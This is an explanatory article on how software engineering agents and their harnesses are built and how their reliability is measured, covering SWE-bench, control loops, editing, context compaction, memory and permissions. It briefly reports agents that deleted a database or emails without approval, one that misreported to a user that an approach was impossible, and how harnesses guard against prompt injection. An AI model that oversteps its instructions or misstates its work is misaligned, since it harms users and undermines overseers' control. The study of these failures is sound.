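# Software engineering agents: how they are built and how their reliability is assessed

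## What a software engineering agent is and what relying on one means

A software engineering agent is a computer program that does programming work in an existing body of code. It combines a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with software that lets the model read files, run commands, edit code and submit the result. A developer describes a task in plain words, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works on it step by step until it has a change to submit or reaches a limit on time or money.

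Software engineering agents are widely used. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Agentic Software Engineering* that software projects had accepted hundreds of thousands of changes made by agents. They also wrote that agents worked quickly but that a large share of their output was not fit to accept, often because a fix was superficial or broke something else in a way that was easy to miss. It is still unclear how far a project can depend on an agent.

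### One bug and its repair

In an invented example, a small Python library turns text into dates. Its files and the history of every change to them sit in a *repository* on a hosting site such as GitHub. A user finds that the library's function `parse_date` accepts "2024-02-28" but stops with an error on "2024-02-29", a real date because 2024 was a leap year. The user describes the problem in an *issue*, a report attached to the repository. A volunteer reads the issue, opens `dates.py` and finds a table of month lengths that gives February 28 days in every year. Fixing it takes a few lines of code. A set of edits like this is a *patch*, and a patch submitted to the project for review is a *pull request*.

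The pull request must then pass two checks. The first is the repository's *test suite*, short programs that call the library with known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A *continuous integration* service runs the suite automatically whenever someone submits or updates a pull request, and reports any failure. Then a *maintainer*, a person with authority to accept or refuse changes, reads the patch and merges it, asks for improvements or rejects it.

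Even this bug has several plausible wrong repairs. Changing 28 to 29 in the table makes "2024-02-29" work, but it also lets through "2023-02-29", a date that never existed. This change is a *regression*, meaning it breaks something that worked before. A more careful volunteer might treat every year divisible by four as a leap year. That works for 2023 and 2024 but fails for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Whether anyone notices depends on whether the suite happens to include a test for 1900 or the maintainer remembers the rule.

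### A model plus a harness

A language model takes in text and produces text, one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it cannot open `dates.py`. If a person pastes the file into a chat, the model can write a corrected version, but the person still has to save it and run the tests. In an agent, the model instead writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run the test suite" or "replace line 14 of this file". The surrounding software executes the request and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model then writes another tool call. This repetition makes the system an agent under the definition in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), where an agent is a model that repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback on them.

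The *harness* is all the software in an agent except the model: the loop, the tools, the rules about what the agent may do, and the code that selects what the model sees. This definition is often written as "agent = model + harness", a formula that Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, trace to a series of articles from early 2026 by Trivedy, an engineer at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Many papers call roughly the same thing a "scaffold". An *evaluation harness* is a separate program that runs a finished agent against a set of test tasks.

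Harnesses differ a great deal. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they had between zero and 37 tools. Every agent that left the model free to act gave it some way to read, search, edit and run code. Rombaut also notes that earlier studies of agent behaviour had paired different harnesses with different models, so nobody could tell whether the harness or the model had caused a difference. A result about an agent therefore applies to its specific combination of harness and model.

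Much of a harness exists because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. The two main models Yang and colleagues used in 2024 had windows of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The repositories in SWE-bench, a widely used set of test tasks, average 438,000 lines of code, which is too much to fit in either window. An agent therefore has to search for the relevant lines. The instructions, the issue, the opened files and the output of every command all share the window. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including the model's outputs, the actions and their results.

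### Grading by hidden tests

Most published figures on agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic way of grading the answers. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for software work by collecting real GitHub issues along with the pull requests that resolved them. The human-written change in each pull request is called the *reference patch*. The agent receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the tests that will grade its work, which are therefore called *hidden tests*.

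The hidden tests are of two kinds. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and must pass once the patch is applied. For the date library, one such test would check that "2024-02-29" yields 29 February 2024. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch. One of these would check that the library rejects "2023-02-29". Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check existing behaviour. A patch counts as correct only if all of them pass. The *resolve rate* is the share of tasks for which the agent's patch is correct.

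Tests can accept a bad patch, which is a *false accept*, or reject a good one, which is a *false reject*. If no hidden test covers 1900, the divisible-by-four repair is a false accept because it passes every test. For an example of a false reject, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a task from Django, a framework for building websites, in which the hidden test requires the exact wording of an error message that an agent had no way of knowing.

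### From single functions to teams of agents

Language models that write code came before software engineering agents. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., July 2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI model whose production version powered the code-completion product GitHub Copilot. Codex was tested on 164 small problems, each asking for one self-contained Python function. It solved 28.8% of them with a single attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and needed only one to succeed. Tasks involving whole repositories proved far harder. When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. A search program picked out files that resembled the issue text, and Claude 2 had to write its patch in a single attempt rather than work as an agent. Even when it was given exactly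 the files that the reference patch had changed, it resolved only 4.8%.

Agents raised these numbers within months. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition reported that its agent Devin, with up to 45 minutes per task, had resolved 79 of 570 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench, or 13.86%. Two months later Yang and colleagues published SWE-agent, which resolved 12.47% of the full set using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The same model had resolved 1.31% with the search-and-write method, which cost 13 cents per resolved task, compared with $1.59 for the agent. Commercial agents for the command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a computer, followed in 2025. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) recorded the releases of Anthropic's Claude Code in February, OpenAI's Codex CLI in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June. He had expected these tools to be a niche interest, but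 was hearing from people who spent hundreds of dollars a month on them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, reported that the agent had finished tasks in a single pass that would have taken a person 45 minutes or more.

By 2026 the jobs had grown to a day or longer, and agents had begun to work in groups. In February Claude Code added teams, in which a lead agent assigns work to others that run in parallel (Osmani, *Claude Code Swarms*, 2026). The same day, Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) described 16 agents that had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Their compiler could compile the Linux kernel. In November Martin and colleagues, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof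 of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that formalising the proof took 30 hours.

However, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so there is little doubt about whether the agents succeeded. Most software cannot be checked this way. The date library's tests, for example, may not cover the year 1900, so code could pass them and still handle that year incorrectly.

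### Five questions about reliability

People who call a tool reliable usually mean more than one thing. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control judge their equipment, and identified consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as four properties separate from raw ability. The maintainer of the date library could therefore ask five questions about an agent, first whether it succeeds at the task and then one about each of these properties.

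1. Does it succeed on this task? The patch should fix leap years, 1900 included, without a regression, and in a form that the maintainer would merge.
2. Does it succeed every time? Models produce their text partly by chance, so two runs on the same issue can end in different patches.
3. Does it hold up when the wording or the environment changes? One user writes a careful report and another writes "feb 29 broken". A command may time out, or a tool may return its results in a new format.
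4. Can one tell when it has failed? An agent that stops and reports that it could not find the cause costs the maintainer little. One that announces a complete fix after the divisible-by-four repair leaves the maintainer to discover the mistake.
5. How bad are its failures? Most are harmless and a few are catastrophic, a pattern that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls common among agents. A useless patch wastes some minutes of review. A command that deletes the repository's data is another matter.

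An average success rate gives only a rough answer to the first of these. Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten tasks ten times. One repairs the same eight tasks in every round and always fails on the other two. The other repairs each of the ten tasks in eight rounds out of ten. Both score 80%. A team could learn which sort of task to keep away from the first agent, but it would have to check everything the second one did. If the second agent's runs are independent, the chance that three attempts at one task all succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Yang and colleagues found something similar early on, when they ran SWE-agent six times on 300 tasks. The average changed rather little, but the outcome on individual tasks could change considerably.

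The average leaves out the remaining questions for simpler reasons. A benchmark normally presents each issue in one wording and one working environment. An unresolved task scores zero whether the agent admitted failure or claimed success, and whether or not it did damage along the way. Rabanser and colleagues recall a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. A resolve rate would count that as one failed task among hundreds. They keep safety out of their own combined reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

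The other properties do not necessarily improve along with success. Rabanser and colleagues found that, across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Even on the first question, a resolve rate gives the odds for tasks like those in the benchmark, by the standard of the benchmark's tests. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that the ranking of agents can shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge. Researchers have accordingly gone about the matter in other ways too, and the kinds of evidence reach different questions:

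| Kind of evidence | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Studies of harness source code | None of the five directly; they show which limits on damage a harness contains |
| Experiments that change the harness and keep the model | Success, and how far it depends on the agent's tools and surroundings |
| Benchmarks with hidden tests | Success, on average and as far as the tests can detect it |
| Repeated runs | Success every time; with reworded tasks, injected faults or stated confidence, also robustness and whether failures are recognisable |
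| Review by maintainers and engineers | Success by the standard of the people who would merge the patch, including faults that tests miss |
| Long task sequences and simulated workplaces | Success over many changes, and the harm that builds up between them |
| Records of pull requests | Success in real projects, in the sense of what maintainers accepted |
| Trials and surveys with developers | Whether agents help people finish real work, and how well those people judge the results |
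| Incident reports | How bad failures can get, though not how often they happen |
| Checks on single changes | Whether one can tell that this particular patch has failed |

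## How the agents work: control loop, tools and editing

For *Inside the Scaffold* (April 2026), Rombaut read the published source code of 13 systems to see how their harnesses work. Rombaut had considered 22 systems but excluded four because they were general-purpose frameworks and five, including Claude Code and Cursor, because they had no readable source.

Rombaut studied one fixed version of each agent's code, tracing the main loop call by call and filling in the same template with what the code does, how to classify it, and the file and line that support the classification. The analysis compares the agents on 12 dimensions in three groups: control, tools and environment, and the management of resources such as the context window. Rombaut worked alone, using AI coding assistants to navigate unfamiliar code and draft first summaries, then checking their output against the source. In a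 later review of 296 claims, Rombaut confirmed 267, corrected 19 (mostly line numbers that had shifted) and left 10 unchanged as minor simplifications. Because Rombaut also did the checking, a second reader might still classify some agents differently.

The study contains no performance measurements, and reading code shows what a harness can do, which may differ from what it usually does. The choice of agents matters too. Barbaste and colleagues, who read eleven systems including a circulated copy of Claude Code's source, point out that Rombaut's sample leans towards programs built for benchmarks. Most of the unusual designs come from that group, while the popular command-line agents have much plainer loops:

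| Control loop | Agents | What sets the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Agentless | The harness |
| User-driven loop | Aider | The user, with automatic repair after each edit |
| Plain loop | SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode | The model |
| Phases | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | The harness between phases, the model within them |
| Depth-first tree search | DARS-Agent | The model, with returns to earlier decisions |
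| Monte Carlo tree search | Moatless Tools | The model, with a scoring rule that picks where to continue |

### The basic loop

The plain loop goes by the name ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, because the model writes down a thought before each action. In outline:

```
history = [instructions, issue]
while steps < step_limit and cost < budget:
    reply = model(history)
    history.append(reply)
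    command = find_command(reply)
    if command is missing:
        history.append("error: give one command")
    elif command is the finish signal:
        return the changes made to the repository
    else:
        history.append(run_in_shell(command))
```

mini-swe-agent, a deliberately small agent from the SWE-agent team, does little more than this. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, found a core loop of 100 lines with one tool, the shell, which is the program that executes typed commands. The harness picks the commands out of the model's ordinary text. Each command starts in a fresh shell, so moving to another directory in one step has no effect on the next.

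Given the leap-year issue, the model might begin with `grep -rn "def parse_date" .`, which searches every file for the function. The harness adds the result, a line in `dates.py`, to the history. The command `cat dates.py` then adds the table of month lengths. A careful model next reproduces the bug with a short Python command and gets the error for "2024-02-29". It changes 28 to 29 and runs the test suite. If a test checks that "2023-02-29" is refused, the output shows a failure, which the model can use to write a proper leap-year rule. But if the new rule is "divisible by four" and no test covers 1900, the suite passes, the model gives the finish signal and the harness returns a wrong patch, because the loop corrects only mistakes that a command exposes.

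The loop also becomes more expensive as it runs, because every call resends the whole history. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens over 20 steps. Model providers can reduce the cost by reusing work on text they have already processed, but harnesses still need a limit. Yang and colleagues stopped SWE-agent at $4 per task. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, whereas failed runs averaged 21 steps and $2.52. Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would add few successes, since the agent had submitted 93% of its correct patches before reaching the limit.

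### Agentless: localise, repair, select

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) doubted that a model should choose its own steps. Agents at the time could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and when a model is bad at noticing its own errors, one mistake can affect every step after it. Their program therefore runs a fixed sequence of stages and calls the model only to do the work within each stage.

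1. *Localise.* The model reads the repository's tree of file names and lists the files that probably need a change. A separate search adds files whose code resembles the issue text. Three files go forward, cut down to the headers of their classes and functions. The model picks the relevant ones, reads their full code and names the places to edit. It repeats this last step four times, which yields four sets of places.
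2. *Repair.* For each set the model writes ten patches, making 40 in all.
3. *Select.* The model writes 40 versions of a test that should reproduce the bug. The program discards those that fail to reproduce it on the old code and takes the most common of the rest. It then runs the repository's existing tests on every patch, keeps the patches that break the fewest, and among these keeps the ones that pass the reproduction test, if there are any. The patch that occurs most often wins, once the program has removed differences in spacing and comments.

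With OpenAI's GPT-4o this cost 70 cents per task: about 15 cents for localisation, 29 for repair and 26 for selection.

The drawback of a fixed order is that each stage receives only what the previous stage passed on. Xia and colleagues measured the resulting losses on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained tasks from SWE-bench. The chosen files included the ones changed by the reference patch in 81.7% of tasks. The classes and functions the model then picked included the code changed by that patch in 58.3%, and each of the four final sets of locations included it in about half. A valid fix can change different code, so these figures probably overstate the losses. But if the first stage overlooks `dates.py`, no later stage can recover it. *PatchPilot* (2025) raises the related objection that Agentless cannot go back and revise its diagnosis or its patches when every candidate fails validation.

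Selection is imperfect as well. For 126 of the 300 tasks, at least one of the 40 patches was correct, but the program submitted a correct one for only 96. Without the reproduction tests, it would have submitted a correct patch for 81, so the tests clearly helped, even though many were wrong. Of the 213 tests that reproduced the bug on the old code, only 94 accepted the reference patch.

Majority voting can also choose a wrong patch because the program counts matching code, which splits the vote among correct patches that are written differently. In the date library, suppose that 20 of the 40 patches use the divisible-by-four rule and the other 20 are right, but 10 of those call Python's built-in leap-year function and 10 spell out the century rule. The wrong patch wins by 20 votes to 10 unless a test covers 1900. Voting protects against a model's occasional mistakes, but not against a mistake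 that the model makes most of the time.

The design is also used in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a model trained partly with a simplified Agentless pipeline. Its shorter localisation stage leaves the model more room to reason about the repair, and training can reward the single, well-defined skill of writing the patch.

### AutoCodeRover: search first, then patch

A less rigid design fixes the phases but lets the model make some choices within them. *AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) gives the model seven search commands for the first phase and no way to change files. The commands search the program's *syntax tree*, which records structure such as which method belongs to which class. The model can therefore request the method `parse_date` in a given file, whereas a plain text search would return every line containing that word. A search for a class returns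 only its outline, which keeps the context short. In each round, the model chooses several searches at once, reads the results and decides whether it has enough information. After at most ten rounds, a separate model call receives the collected code and gets three attempts to write a patch that can be applied to the files and has valid syntax.

This should keep the agent from editing before the cause is clear and from filling the context window with irrelevant code. AutoCodeRover cost 43 cents and used 37,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench Lite, compared with $2.51 and 245,000 tokens for SWE-agent. However, its limited command set caused some failures. SWE-agent solved 23 tasks that AutoCodeRover did not, mainly because AutoCodeRover's model kept trying to call search commands that did not exist.

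When a failing test is available, AutoCodeRover can also calculate where to look, using an older technique called *spectrum-based fault localisation*. It rests on the idea that a faulty method runs often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. The version in AutoCodeRover's code gives each method the score

f / √(F × (f + p))

where f is the number of failing tests that run the method, p the number of passing tests that run it, and F the number of failing tests overall. If the date library has one failing test, and that test and three passing ones all run the month-length function, the function scores 1 / √(1 × 4) = 0.5. A function that only passing tests run scores zero. The model receives the five highest-scoring methods as hints. AutoCodeRover solved 66 tasks with these hints and 57 without, but Zhang and colleagues had computed the scores from the developers' own tests for each issue.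 A maintainer with a fresh bug report does not have those yet.

### Aider: the user picks the files

Aider leaves the search for relevant files to the user, who names the files that the model should see. The model replies with edits in a specified text format. It has no tools and never opens a file on its own, so the user is responsible if it works on the wrong file.

The model gets an overview of the rest of the repository, called the *repository map*. Aider analyses every source file and records which files refer to functions or classes defined in others. It ranks the files with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine. A file ranks high if many other files depend on it, and higher still if those files rank high themselves. Names mentioned in the conversation get ten times the normal weight, and files the user has added get fifty times. Aider fills the map from the top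 of the ranking, up to a fixed number of tokens.

After each edit, Aider can work without the user to run a *linter*, a program that finds errors in code without executing it, and then the tests. If either reports a problem, Aider sends the output back to the model for repair, up to a set number of times. In the date library, the tests would catch the 28-to-29 mistake if they cover 2023. This design involves little exploration, but it needs a user who knows or can guess where the bug is and who stays to review the result.

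### Going back to an earlier decision

A plain loop has a single history, so a poor early decision stays in it. In *DARS*, Aggarwal, Kamal and colleagues (2025) saw SWE-agent repeatedly add the same closing bracket after that repair had failed. Their DARS-Agent first completes one attempt. It then returns to an early decision, shows the model the result of the first choice, samples three alternatives and has the model pick one to pursue. To limit branching, it does this only at four kinds of action: creating a file, appending to one, editing, and submitting. Returning to the submission step, for instance, gives the model another chance to notice that its fix has broken something.

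Seeing the complete record of the first attempt seems to help the agent. In a small trial on 20 tasks, it solved ten with the complete record and five when it saw only the next five steps. The extra attempts are expensive. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DARS-Agent cost $12.24 per task, compared with $1.61 for an improved SWE-agent without branching. Some of the work is repeated because the harness resets its container (an isolated environment for running code) at a branch point and reruns every earlier command. A reviewer model then chooses among the finished patches. DARS-Agent produced at least one correct patch for 55% of the tasks and submitted a correct one for 47%.

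DARS-Agent keeps no running estimate of which branches are doing well. Moatless Tools can do so with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, built on top of it. Each state of the work is a node in a tree, and each action leads to a new node. The search repeats four steps:

1. Select a promising node.
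2. Let the model take a new action from there.
3. Have a second model call judge the result, with a number from −100 to +100 and a written explanation.
4. Pass the number back up the tree, so that every earlier decision on the path gets a revised estimate.

For the selection step Antoniades and colleagues use the formula

V + C √(ln N / n) + α e^(−β(d−1)) − γ √d

V is the estimated value of an action, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the number of visits to the state it starts from, and d its depth in the tree. C, α, β and γ are constants. The second term raises the scores of actions that the search has rarely tried, the third raises the scores of early decisions, and the last lowers the scores of actions on very long branches. For example, with C = 50 and the depth terms left out, an action valued at 60 and tried on eight of nine visits scores 60 + 50√(ln 9 / 8), or about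 86. An action valued at 40 and tried once scores about 114, so the search tries it next.

The written explanations matter at least as much as the numbers, because without them the model tended to repeat nearly the same action when it returned to a node. In one task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the agent's tests passed and it ended its work. The judging model gave a low score and named cases that the tests had missed. On the second visit the agent wrote tests for those cases, which failed, and then produced a correct fix. The divisible-by-four patch needs this kind of feedback. However, the judge is also a language model and can be wrong. In early versions it gave low scores to useful searches because it misread their purpose, until Antoniades and colleagues wrote separate instructions for searching, planning and editing.

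To choose the final patch, the agent uses several model calls to generate arguments for and against up to five candidates. When the search had found a correct patch, this debate method selected it 84% of the time, compared with 73% for selection by score alone. Moatless Tools keeps file changes in memory and copies them at each branch, so it doesn't need to replay commands as DARS-Agent does. But the many model calls are still expensive, at 14 times the cost of a single run according to Aggarwal and colleagues.

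### Five building blocks

Rombaut reduces all these designs to five building blocks:

- the ReAct loop;
- generate-test-repair, as in Aider's response to failed tests;
- plan-execute, where the model makes a plan before it acts;
- multi-attempt retry, which starts the task afresh;
- tree search.

Eleven of the 13 agents combine several control-loop building blocks. The other two are deliberately minimal: Agentless is only a pipeline, and mini-swe-agent is only a ReAct loop. The blocks are easy to combine because one can run inside another. SWE-agent can run several complete ReAct attempts, possibly with different models, and have a reviewer model choose the best. Moatless Tools uses the same code for a single step in either a plain loop or a tree search, depending on a setting.

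Developers probably combine these blocks because each deals with a different failure. Feedback from tests helps when the model is nearly right. A fresh start helps when its approach is wrong and the history keeps leading it back to the same approach. Planning may help when the model would otherwise edit too soon. This is an interpretation, since a study of source code cannot show that any combination works better.

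The combinations make success rates harder to interpret. Rombaut notes that an agent that writes mediocre patches but samples 40 and chooses well may outscore an agent that writes one good patch. A maintainer who pays for a single attempt would want to know which kind of agent produced the score.

### Tools and an interface made for models

The number of tools ranges from none in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools, where a typical session uses about 15. This is mostly a difference in how agents divide similar capabilities into tools. Moatless Tools has separate tools for finding a class, a function or a snippet of code, while mini-swe-agent does all of this with shell commands. With more tools, the model has less work to do in composing each command but more options to confuse. Prometheus reduces the options by showing the model only some of its tools at each stage, so the stage that verifies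 a fix can run commands but cannot edit. Codex CLI instead rebuilds its list of tools before every model call, in case new ones have become available.

SWE-agent is based on the idea that a model is a new kind of user that needs its own interface. A model has to process all the output it receives, including irrelevant parts that a person would skim past, and these can mislead it. Yang and colleagues settled on four principles: simple commands, few steps for common operations, short but informative feedback, and guardrails that stop an error from spreading. SWE-agent's file viewer therefore shows 100 lines at a time. Its search returns at most 50 results and prompts the model to narrow any query that matches more.

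Some of their findings would surprise a designer of software for people. They tried a search tool that steps through matches one at a time, as in an ordinary text editor. The model looked at every match and used up its budget, and the agent solved 12% of SWE-bench Lite, fewer than the 15.7% it solved with no search tool. With the summarised search, it solved 18%. Showing 100 lines of a file worked better than showing 30 lines or the whole file.

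These results came from GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models need less help from the interface. The same team later built mini-swe-agent to test whether an agent a hundredth of the size would work nearly as well. An early version, *Nano SWE Agent*, had about 200 lines of code in total and a 65% success rate on GitHub issues, according to its PyPI page. This suggests that a capable model can resolve many issues with a plain shell, but it doesn't show how much a special interface would still add, because the models had changed along with the harness. The SWE-bench team now uses mini-swe-agent as the common harness for a leaderboard that compares models. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) instead treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a stopgap and argues that developers should redesign software itself so that machines can call it directly.

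OpenHands, an open-source agent first released as OpenDevin, adopted an approach called CodeAct, in which the model acts by writing code. This helps with repetitive tasks. To check the date library, the model can write a short loop that tries 29 February in every year from 1900 to 2100 and compares the results with Python's own calendar. That single action tests 201 dates and shows that the divisible-by-four rule fails on 1900 and 2100. With a tool that accepts one date per call, the same check would take 201 calls, and the model would probably stop after three or four. Code can also do much more damage than a narrow tool, so OpenHands runs it inside a container. Later versions combine code with ordinary tools, including an editor and a web browser.

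### Finding the relevant code

Eight of the 13 agents leave the search to the model. Their harness offers general commands such as `grep` and does not analyze the code itself. The other five do some of that work in the harness, as with Aider's map, AutoCodeRover's syntax trees and Agentless's gradual narrowing. Prometheus goes furthest by storing the repository's structure in a database that the model can query, and it covers 20 programming languages. Only Moatless Tools lets the model search by meaning, so a query about "leap years" could find a function whose code never uses those words.

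Preparing such an index takes time and limits the agent to the languages it can analyse. AutoCodeRover's syntax-tree search, for example, works only for Python. The plain commands work in any language, but the model has to come up with the right search term, which is harder for some issues than others. Xia and colleagues classified the tasks in SWE-bench Lite and found that about half of the issue texts identified the file to change. Where the text gave no clue to the location, the commercial agents did better than Agentless, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the agents' more elaborate search tools. A high success rate may therefore be partly due to well-written bug reports.

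### How edits fail

The model has to express each change in a form that the harness can apply. The original SWE-agent had the model give a range of line numbers and the new text. If the range is one line too short, some old code stays in the file, which may no longer run. Aggarwal and colleagues traced many syntax and indentation errors to this format and replaced it with Aider's, in which the model quotes the old text along with the new.

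Exact string replacement of this kind now appears in five of the 13 agents. Mistakes usually show at once, because the harness changes nothing and reports an error if the quoted text does not occur in the file. The quotation must also be specific. The number 28 might occur in several places in `dates.py`, so the model would have to quote "31, 28, 31" to be sure of changing the table. Aider supports 13 edit formats and picks one to suit the model, because some models handle one format better than another. For Anthropic's models, Agentless has an unusual variant that offers an editing tool that always reports success. Agentless collects the requested edits and applies them afterwards, so the model never sees whether they worked.

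Failed edits were common in 2024. With GPT-4 Turbo, 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs contained at least one. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. SWE-agent runs a linter on every edit, discards any that would introduce a serious error such as broken syntax, and shows the model what went wrong. Without this check, the agent solved 15% of the tasks instead of 18%.

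Code can pass a linter and still be wrong, for example if a table gives February 29 days every year. Yang and colleagues used a model to sort 248 of SWE-agent's failures by cause, after finding that it agreed with their own labels 87% of the time on a sample. Chains of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the failures. In 52%, the edits were applied, but the new code was wrong or too narrow to resolve the issue.

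## How the agents handle context, permissions and delegation

A hundred-line loop can resolve many GitHub issues, but OpenAI's Codex CLI had grown to about 1.1 million lines of code by July 2026. To find out what production harnesses add, Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven. Four come from companies that train models: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The others are OpenHands, Aider, mini-swe-agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a messaging assistant that passes coding work to other agents, so counts out of eleven include one system that does not edit code itself. Much of the extra code handles safety, error recovery, the user interface and extensions, and relatively little of it deals with solving the task.

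Barbaste and colleagues divide a harness into seven subsystems. Even the smallest harness has some version of each, or deliberately leaves it out:

| Subsystem | Smallest form | Largest form |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | mini-swe-agent: one loop around a shell | OpenHands: a saved log of events, with parallel tool calls |
| Connection to the model | mini-swe-agent: one library call, one prompt template | Hermes: five connection methods, 29 provider profiles |
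| Tools | mini-swe-agent: the shell | Claude Code: 43 tools, some loaded only on demand |
| Memory and context | mini-swe-agent: the full history, without limit | Codex CLI: an agent that keeps notes across sessions |
| Safety and permissions | mini-swe-agent: limits on cost and steps | Codex CLI: written rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox |
| Delegation | Aider: none | Claude Code: agents that start further agents |
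| Extensions | mini-swe-agent: replaceable Python parts | Pi: a small core to which extensions add almost everything |

### Fitting a long run into the context window

At 2,000 tokens per step, as in the earlier example, an agent fills a 200,000-token window after 100 steps. Since each call resends the history, the model has processed about 10.1 million tokens in total by then. Fan and colleagues, cited by Rombaut, called this growth a "token snowball" and found that failed attempts could use up to four times the resources of successful ones.

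*Compaction* replaces older history with something shorter. If the harness cuts the history from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 after step 50, the total for 100 steps falls to about 5.7 million tokens, including the call that writes the summary. The run can also continue well past step 100.

The mildest method removes only old tool output. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that keeps the most recent 40,000 tokens of output and replaces the rest with a placeholder. The commands stay in the history, so the agent can run them again. Rerunning `cat dates.py` recovers the file's contents, but no command can recreate the log of a failure that happened only once.

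Seven of the eleven harnesses have a model summarise the history when it reaches a threshold. Gemini CLI does this at half the model's context limit and keeps the latest 30% of the history word for word. Claude Code does it when about 13,000 tokens remain, then reloads up to five files. OpenCode prescribes headings for the summary, such as the objective, the state of the work and the next move. The next time the history is summarised, OpenCode has the model update the old summary, because one written from scratch could more easily omit an early decision.

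The model that writes a summary must predict what will matter later. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can reread its files, whereas a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. The agent waited for approval until compaction, but afterwards deleted emails without it in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the condition. A coding agent could lose an instruction such as "do not rename public functions" in the same way, even if the summary kept the details of a leap-year bug it was fixing.

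Compaction can also remove an agent's decisions. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined a session in which an agent chose a way to clean up text copied from a terminal. The decision appeared only in the model's reasoning, which compaction removed before the agent had written any of the code. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible. Compaction in that session used fixed rules rather than a summarising model, so avoiding summaries does not prevent this kind of loss.

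A summary can also introduce unsupported information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that the model cannot tell which entries come from real output and which the summariser inferred. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed an entry in the summary, and no earlier output supported 22 of those entries. Hermes puts a notice before each summary telling the model to treat it as background, not instructions.

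*You don't need long context* (2026) points out that the losses add up when a harness summarises a summary. After compaction, Codex CLI warns that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

*CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that keeps exact excerpts of the conversation and drops the bulky parts, but discards even the excerpts after two compactions. Hermes stores the full history in a database that the agent can search, which helps only if the model detects that something is missing. Mistral Vibe protects users' rules more simply, by putting the user's earlier messages back into the context alongside the summary.

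### Memory between sessions

Compaction works within one session, but several harnesses also carry information into the next. Barbaste and colleagues found that these harnesses differ mainly in who writes the notes and who checks them.

In Codex CLI, a background process extracts facts from recent sessions, and an agent without network access merges them into stored notes. No one has to approve the result. In Gemini CLI, an agent also proposes changes, but they go to an inbox where the user accepts or rejects them. Hermes limits its memory to two files of 2,200 and 1,375 characters. Pi and mini-swe-agent keep no such notes.

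Having the user review an agent's memories is slower than saving them without review, but a false memory could do harm for a long time. For example, if an agent wrongly records that a date library is meant to treat every fourth year as a leap year, later agents may defend the bug.

### Deciding what may run

An agent with a shell can run any command that its user could, unless the harness prevents it. Codex CLI lets users write rules that allow a command, require approval for it or forbid it. A rule can allow every command beginning with `git status`, for example. It can also include examples of commands that should and should not match, which the harness checks when it loads the rules. For the date library, a maintainer might allow the agent to run the tests, require approval before it installs a package and forbid `git push`.

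Default permissions vary widely. OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project folder and asks about files outside it. Gemini CLI offers four modes, from read-only planning to a YOLO mode that approves every action. Hermes also has a YOLO mode, but it still blocks twelve kinds of command, including erasing a disk. Hermes reads the YOLO setting once, at startup, so that a *prompt injection* (an instruction planted in text that the agent reads) cannot turn the mode on later.

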